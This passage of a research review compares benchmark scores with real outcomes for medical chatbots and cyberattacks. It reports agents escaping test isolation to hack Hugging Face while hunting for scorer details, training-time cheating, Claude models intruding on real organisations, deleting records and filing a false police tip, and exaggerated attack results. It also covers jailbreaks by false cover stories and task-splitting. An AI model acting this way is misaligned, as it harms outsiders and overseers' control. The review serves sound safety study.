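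Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could answer, and one trusted a model because it "seemed pretty confident". Others noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it. Thirty conversations are too few to show how often each of these problems occurs.

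### Exam questions as a predictor

Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam scores would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on the questions about a condition with the results of the people who used that model for the matching scenario.

The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing a service. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so exam scores didn't predict which illnesses people would struggle with.

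Some of these exam scores are unreliable because MedQA had only six suitable questions on tinnitus and ten on brain haemorrhage. The trial also included only three models, too few to show whether people would do better with a model that has a higher overall exam score.

### Simulated patients

Trials would be much cheaper if a language model could stand in for the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. They gave it a scenario, told it to use everyday language and not invent symptoms, and had it consult each of the three models.

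In 300 conversations, the simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and choosing the right service 57.3 percent of the time. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did.

The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing a service, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were ten scenarios per model, but they give no reason to trust the simulation.

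Simulated users in other fields are also often easier to deal with than real people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for AI agents, describes a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. Many of the simulators were so polite and forgiving that they created an "easy mode" for the model being tested.

Researchers can make simulated patients harder to understand. When *VeriSim* (2026) added communication problems to its patients, the diagnostic accuracy of one medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, fell from 79.2 to 63.1 percent. A smaller one, BioMistral-7B, fell from 64.2 to 41.8 percent. Adding these problems makes the results less overoptimistic, but the evidence for VeriSim's quality is that experts and a language model rated its conversations as realistic, which doesn't show that the simulation predicts how real patients would fare.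 A convincing simulation can also be wrong in its details. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire, and found that their answers to individual questions differed.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which participants and their simulated twins showed similar trends. Simulation may therefore work for some questions, but a developer would need data from real people to know which ones.

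### How much a better benchmark could fix

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used the Oxford data to estimate how much each missing piece of context contributed to the drop in how often conditions were named.

| What the model or user had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model answers from the doctors' full description | 95% |
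| Model answers a single message from a participant | 83% |
| Model answers over a whole conversation | 64% |
| Participant gives the final answer | 34% |

The first 31 points of the drop come from how people describe their symptoms and talk with the model, which a benchmark could include. Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 to what people do with the advice, which only a study of people can measure. They conclude that better benchmarks could close about half the gap, though they warn that figures from one trial may not apply elsewhere. They recommend starting with a benchmark, then testing the model on real users' messages, and running a trial only for the remaining questions.

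The second half of the gap may not be permanent. A model that asked more questions and ended with one clear recommendation might convey much more of what it knows to the user, but a developer would have to test it on people to find out.

### Written scenarios and real illness

To protect participants, Bean and colleagues used written scenarios rather than real patients in the Oxford trial, which could have affected the results in either direction. A real patient can check a symptom when the model asks about it, and has more reason to take care than someone earning £2.25 for a study. But a real patient may be frightened, and has no written description to copy from. The scenarios covered common conditions, so the results might differ for rare ones. The models were from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' higher scores will help real users.

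Written scenarios can also make a newer system look dangerous. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its answers to 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The system underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent when relatives in the scenario played down the symptoms.

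*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that the format of such a test affects how many failures it finds. If so, the 52 percent can't be used to estimate how often real users get dangerous advice. The ketoacidosis answers are still concerning, especially since real users may leave out symptoms that the scenarios included.

### Trials with real patients

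Some trials from 2026 found clear benefits. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and carers at two medical centres in western China. Before seeing a specialist, patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations then averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 without the chatbot, and patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44.

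Unlike the Oxford models, PreA didn't depend on people knowing which symptoms to mention, because it interviewed them. The trial doesn't show that patients became healthier, though, and shorter consultations aren't always better.

Google's trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), analysed conversations with 802 American adults, most of them preparing for a doctor's appointment. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Others used one that gathered background information, explained what to expect and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the model's exam score couldn't have predicted any difference between them. Yet 73.8 percent of people who used the second chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0 percent of those who used the first.

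Doctors who reviewed the conversations also preferred the structured version, but their ratings had no significant correlation with the patients' ratings. Expert reviews alone would therefore have been a poor measure of how well a given conversation served the patient. Google was testing its own product, and participants answered the survey after only 460 of the 866 conversations.

Two trials in Africa also measured medical results, though the users were health workers. In Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma. About half of the officers received automatic AI advice as they filled in patients' records. Their odds of writing an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times those of officers without AI. But treatment failed within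 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group, compared with 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the AI may have reduced failures somewhat or not at all.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious warnings and judged 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 19.5 percent. As in the Oxford study, the quality of the advice poorly predicted what people did with it.

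The second trial, reported in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), took place at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after receiving AI feedback. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the AI-assisted plans, but doctors at the clinics saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections. The health workers were only slightly more likely to follow advice that agreed with the on-site doctor than advice that didn't, and they had nearly as much trouble as the Oxford participants in picking out the good suggestions.

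### Whether benchmarks can show readiness

In *Position*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue that developers should use benchmarks to find promising medical models but never to justify releasing one. They point out that many accurate systems have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. In one version of their abstract, they write that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" readiness. In the conference version, they write more mildly that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about it.

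The evidence better supports the milder claim, because a low score can still be a good reason not to release a model. In the Oxford trial, the models' weak results at choosing a service were a warning of this kind.

Better medical benchmarks are possible too. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review that found only 5 percent of studies of medical language models used real patient data. In the same article, Deborah Raji, a critic of general benchmarks, calls for tests based on what people ask these systems and how hospitals use them. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers can and should check medical benchmarks against real clinical tasks.

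Hospital admissions and deaths are so rare in primary care that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them, the Kenyan team estimates. There is even less evidence on what members of the public do after consulting a chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice mostly measured what they said they intended to do and seldom tracked whether they went to a doctor.

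## What attackers and defenders have done with AI

Researchers can't study criminals and spies in randomised trials, so most of what outsiders know about their use of AI comes from reports by security firms, national agencies and the companies whose models they misused. These reports describe real victims, but seldom give enough detail to compare the damage with a model's test scores.

### Four campaigns

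Investigators have published an unusual amount about four campaigns. In August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who stole organisations' data and demanded money to keep it private. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described spying that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an attacker with little skill who got into hundreds of firewalls. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the best-documented case from the second half of 2026, which involves Russian-speaking spies. Microsoft had described one of their methods in July.

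| Campaign | AI used | What people did | What the AI did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, mid-2025 | Claude Code, model not named | Supplied methods, a cover story and goals | Scanned for targets, helped break in, sorted stolen data, wrote ransom notes | At least 17 organisations potentially affected, demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 |
| Chinese espionage, September 2025 | Claude Code, model not named | Chose about 30 targets and approved the main steps | 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | A handful of break-ins, stolen passwords and internal data |
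| Firewall break-ins, January–February 2026 | At least two commercial services, not named | Ran standard hacking tools | Wrote extra tools and step-by-step plans | Over 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries, several organisations' password databases |
| Russian espionage, disclosed September 2026 | Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models across all the cases) | Set up and adjusted automated workflows | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware, sorted stolen data | Emails from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 identity records |

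Both attackers in the 2025 cases got around Claude's safety training by lying. The extortionist gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that presented the work as authorised security testing. The Chinese group claimed to work for security companies and split its attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Hacking puzzles don't measure how easily an attacker can deceive a model in this way.

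The extortionist let Claude choose how to enter networks and which data to take. Claude also used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. Anthropic reports the demands but not whether anyone paid.

In one example from the Chinese campaign, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also exaggerated its successes, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The 80 to 90 percent figure measures how the work was divided, not how much harm AI added. A state-backed group might have hired people to do the same work, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many targets the group would have breached without Claude.

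The firewall attacker used AI-written programs to search the internet for login pages that should have been private and try common passwords on them, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. Once inside, the attacker stole passwords and went after backup systems, as criminals often do before locking a victim's files for ransom. The attacker's own notes record repeated failures against updated software and closed connections. The AI produced accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't adapt when the network differed from the plan.

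The Russian-speaking group was far more skilled. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic's findings fit earlier reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has tied to Russia's SVR intelligence service. The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, then rewrote and retested any that was caught until it passed. This happened before the malware reached a victim, so a failed attempt did the group little harm. An unreliable model can still be useful when it can keep retrying, so a low score on a single attempt at evading detection could be falsely reassuring.

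### Whether scores gave any warning

The reports don't name the model versions, so nobody outside the companies can match these campaigns to exact scores, but other results from the period allow a rough comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about two weeks after Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign, had a time horizon of only 16 minutes on AISI's hacking tasks. No model completed AISI's simulated company network until April 2026.

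The models used in the 2025 campaigns therefore probably couldn't take over a small practice network alone, but they helped people break into real organisations. The Chinese operators could choose their targets, correct Claude's mistakes and move on after a failure. If "a handful" of break-ins means five, the group succeeded against about one target in six. That would be a poor benchmark score, but five breached organisations could be an excellent result for a spy agency.

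So models with modest scores, by the standards of late 2026, had almost certainly already done harm. It's less clear whether their scores on capture-the-flag puzzles were modest. Puzzle scores rose quickly, and Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of Cybench by February 2026, the month the firewall campaign ended. Amazon hasn't said which models the firewall attacker used. If the attacker had access to one that good, the failures on updated systems would show that a high puzzle score can mean little when the person using the model is unskilled.

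Anthropic's 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, the Mythos class and Fable. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack tasks made by Irregular, Opus 4.8 finished 16.6 percent of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2 percent and Mythos 5 36.7 percent. The known victims were attacked with weaker models, so ranking Anthropic's models by score would have wrongly predicted the most harm from Mythos. The scores can still be accurate, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos and put extra safeguards on Fable, and availability mattered more than the difference in ability.

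Attackers seem to think a model's ability matters. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. Every attempt failed. The group presumably expected a better model to be worth the effort.

Coding tests may be closer to what many attackers need than hacking puzzles are. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity. The most common use was building attack tools such as malware, which 67.3 percent of the accounts did. According to Amazon, the firewall attacker's programs were crude and failed in unusual situations. An open-source maintainer would probably have rejected them, but an attacker only needs a program to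 work on enough victims. Coding scores overstate a model's value to professionals because code can pass a test without being good software, and this gap may therefore matter less to criminals.

### Easy targets and hard puzzles

The firewall campaign suggests that attackers gain more from attacking many easy targets quickly than from solving hard puzzles. Reports from late 2026 mostly support this. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's November assessment that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and attributed it largely to free attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

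That software runs AI agents that look for weaknesses and attack them without further instructions. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that such agents succeeded in four of five confirmed attacks on Swiss organisations. Two of the victims ran critical infrastructure, though neither suffered a major disruption. Italy's national response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours by combining known flaws, bad settings and stolen passwords.

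Several other cases give an idea of the speed and cost:

- An attacker allegedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 companies' websites for about $5,000, or less than $50 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026).
- The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who did what the title says, for money.
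- In an attack on an internet provider, the intruder planted hidden access programs on three servers within 13 minutes, as Microsoft's investigation showed in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).
- Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. In one of the group's break-ins, which Anthropic describes, a single stolen key led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

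In terms of expected harm, AI has mainly increased the number of attempts, which benchmarks don't measure.

But AI has also solved hard problems for attackers. In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no update exists to fix it. According to Google, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented that (*Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*).

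Anthropic's report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had Claude reverse-engineer security products, guess where they were vulnerable, write exploits and test them on copies in the group's own laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product, but it also relied on weak or stolen passwords to enter networks. These results came from models below the Mythos class.

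A case from November makes it harder to separate easy targets from hard puzzles. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that compares widely used software before and after a security update, identifies the flaw the update fixes, writes an exploit and launches it. Writing the exploit may be difficult, but the attacker can then reuse it on every machine that lacks the update. Victim data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

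ExploitBench measured an important part of the skill needed for this kind of attack. It tests whether a model can write an exploit from a description of a flaw, whereas the Russian-speaking hackers' system first had to work out the flaw from the update. A high score was still a reasonable warning that someone might automate exploit writing, but it couldn't show how often the exploits would work on live websites. After patches for two flaws in PHP, a common web programming language, came out in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them.

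Attacks on easy targets account for most of the damage in these reports so far. Their true share could be lower, because an agent that tries thousands of passwords is much easier to notice than a spy who uses one new exploit.

### The debate over Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed the model was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. The company restricted access and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to secure their software. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several hacking tests and that its release hadn't caused a catastrophe.

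Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) compiled the public evidence. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), at a level expected in about November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

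Some of the sceptics' comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The sceptics also relied on nearly saturated benchmarks. Newer tests such as ExploitBench showed a clear gap between the two models. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had access to Mythos Preview, also found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit. In this case, the jump in scores matched a change that experienced users noticed.

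Models' ability to find flaws was harder to judge, because no unsaturated benchmark measured it. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 major organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching than before, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

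Two other pieces of evidence support this explanation. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been few flaws left for even a much better model to find.

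Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check the results. A benchmark that counts only correct discoveries would not measure either one.

Events since June have not settled how dangerous Mythos would have been if Anthropic had released it freely. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued security updates at record rates over the summer, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by September. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive said that Linux's maintainers had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts still hadn't seen a matching increase in exploitation, Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in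 coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Google, by contrast, counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. Both accounts can be true, because Google counted flaws rather than victims, and a new flaw may affect only a few organisations. Google's total also doesn't show how many of the 22 involved AI.

By late November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed to old weaknesses and cheap models rather than anything that required Mythos. AISI had concluded from its own tests that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. Attackers did go on to exploit such systems, but they used other models.

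### What defenders found

Two British exercises add to the doubts about how much the choice of model matters for finding flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long pilot in which nine government organisations used leading models to search their public code for flaws. The centre began from the view that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model will help find and repair real flaws.

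Teams met for weekly hackathons and built their own software around the models. One team ran each codebase through six AI agents in sequence, and each agent challenged the previous one's conclusions. One agent downgraded a warning after finding a backup mechanism. Another team ran ordinary scanners first, then had a model investigate whether an attacker could combine the weaknesses the scanners found.

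The pilot produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. Some were weaknesses the organisations already knew about and had protected against, but others were new and serious. In one case, an outsider could have made an automated system run commands by putting them in a comment on a government code page. The attacker might then have stolen access keys and altered the code of a major digital service. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

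The centre concluded that how teams used a model mattered more than which model they used, and that many leading and slightly older models scanned code about equally well. This fits Epoch AI's explanation that spending drove much of the increase in discoveries. But the pilot wasn't a controlled comparison, and the best findings depended heavily on human experts.

In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI compared three ways of searching for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research system over two weeks. All three assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access. Asking a model to review the source code took little effort to set up and produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, but many of the flagged issues were minor, impossible to exploit or the result of deliberate design choices. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method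 took the most human time overall.

Results were more useful when an AI agent attacked the running system or a security researcher directed the model step by step. Both methods uncovered a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the full route for less than £150. AISI notes that this kind of work resembles its cyber ranges, so the ranges appear to test a skill that matters on at least one real system.

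The exercise also gave some evidence on detection, which most hacking tests leave out. A basic commercial alert system didn't flag any of the agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' permissions. An attacker's chance of success could therefore depend as much on the victim's monitoring as on the model, though AISI tried only two monitoring systems.

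All the models AISI used found something worth repairing, so defenders don't need the most powerful model to benefit, and neither do attackers. Defenders have more to do than attackers once they find a flaw, because they must check it, write a repair and install it without breaking anything. In the government pilot, agents flagged possible flaws far faster than people could check them. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in Martin's September article that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

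### What threat reports cannot show

None of these sources gives a reliable success rate for AI-assisted attacks. Amazon counted more than 600 compromised firewalls but didn't publish how many the attacker had tried. The success rate would be about one in ten if the attacker tried 6,000 firewalls, but about one in a thousand if the attacker tried 600,000. The Swiss figure of four successes in five confirmed attacks is no more reliable, because victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation that blocked an attack may not have noticed it or known that AI was involved.

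A model's developer also sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic acknowledges that it could observe only the Claude part of the Chinese campaign. The firewall attacker used at least two AI services, so no single provider would have seen all of the attacker's requests. If criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer sees none of their activity. When attackers use stolen access keys, their activity appears to come from the legitimate customer.

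Attackers who get caught may differ from the rest. Amazon learned so much about the firewall campaign because the attacker left plans and victims' data unprotected on a public server. More careful criminals are less likely to appear in such reports. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its 2026 selection as the most notable and novel activity it had found, not typical misuse. Developers and security firms may have commercial reasons to emphasise the danger or their own success in stopping it.

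The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) shows how limited the evidence of AI use in attacks is. By 17 November 2026 it contained 289 reported attacks since 2023, including network break-ins and frauds that used imitation voices and faces. Investigators or others with direct evidence had confirmed the use of AI in 146 of them. Only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, and the model was identified in only 119.

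The database lists 80 incidents for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. Over the same period, the share in which AI carried out part of the attack, instead of only assisting a person, rose from 16 to 45 percent. This agrees with what the NCSC and Google have observed. But the database counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for AI or journalists covering it more.

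Even the 119 incidents with a named model aren't enough to tell whether benchmark scores predict harm. A model may appear often because it is good at hacking, because millions of people use it, or because its developer publishes more about misuse than other developers do. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know the exact version involved in each incident and roughly how many people had tried to misuse it. Developers could at least publish the version, which probably wouldn't help attackers much.

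## Unintended harm by AI agents during tests and internal use

When criminals and spies attack with AI, a person decides to do harm. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents taking hacking tests had broken into outside organisations without being asked to. Scores on such tests measure what a model can do, but the break-ins depended just as much on what the models tended to do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

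Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a program and one real flaw in it, which the agent must use to take control of the program and retrieve a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that getting the flag any other way would not count. OpenAI had switched off its hacking safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and intended to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

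Starting on 8 July, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Some also reached the internet. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and copied private code and a limited amount of private data. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

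The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They went into Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about the scorer. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Around 60 percent mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 percent mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other attempts.

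OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents expected. They could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks, so the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found an agent that declined to take part because the activity was malicious, but such concerns rarely changed what agents did.

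METR's account of the motives is less certain than its account of the events. Its team, which included a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do much of the reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

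OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. But OpenAI found that training had also contributed. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing it had obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of cheating became more common during one of the training runs that led to the research model.

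### Four intrusions by Claude

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in capture-the-flag tasks from the same outside supplier. The instructions didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. They stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

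| Model | What it did to real systems | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly called the internet a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
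| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped on realising the mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't studied this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because Claude had apparently mistaken its targets for part of the simulation. By September, it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed, and it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could hurt someone.

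Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 support this revised judgement. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies classified 79 percent of the responses as signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly described only 1 percent that way during the incident.

The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the malicious software, adding evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged that its target might be real 88 percent of the time, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the original plan only when a message stated outright that it had reached the live internet, and in 22 percent of those reruns it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

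Anthropic considers the incidents serious, and more severe than anything in its earlier system cards, but doesn't regard them as a new kind of failure. Each model worked alone on its assigned task and didn't try to hide what it had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on the public model Fable 5 would have stopped the three cases it studied closely. Luck partly limited the damage from Mythos 5, as Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install suspicious software to examine it.

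### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes smaller incidents on live websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of these incidents, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

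Haiku models are Anthropic's small, cheap models, and sending a tip through a website takes no hacking skill. Ranking Claude models by their hacking scores would have given no reason to check a Haiku model for this behavior.

### What the score leaves out

An ExploitGym score counts correct flags. Under OpenAI's scoring, an agent that exploited the intended flaw would have received the same credit as one that calculated the flag without touching the program. An agent that broke into another company and then ran out of time would have scored zero, the same as one that gave up after an hour.

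In the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident, agents that were failing their tasks did most of the damage, although developers treat failed tasks as evidence that a model isn't yet dangerous. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate only 60 to 70 percent of its tasks are possible, because some real flaws can crash a program but can't give anyone control of it. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

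The agents' behaviour would not have harmed outsiders if the test environment had been as closed as OpenAI thought. OpenAI had some warning that it wasn't. An internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. After the affected system failed in early July, OpenAI repaired it, then restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were communicating again the next day. A benchmark score does not reflect any of these decisions.

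This kind of harm can also happen without a faulty barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the test where the model affected real people and organisations.

The models' tendencies to cause harm also differed in ways that their abilities wouldn't predict. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent each for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is a better hacker than Mythos 5, so anyone judging the danger by hacking scores alone would have expected it to do more harm. The simulation may not be a good guide to real behaviour, since the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings weren't real.

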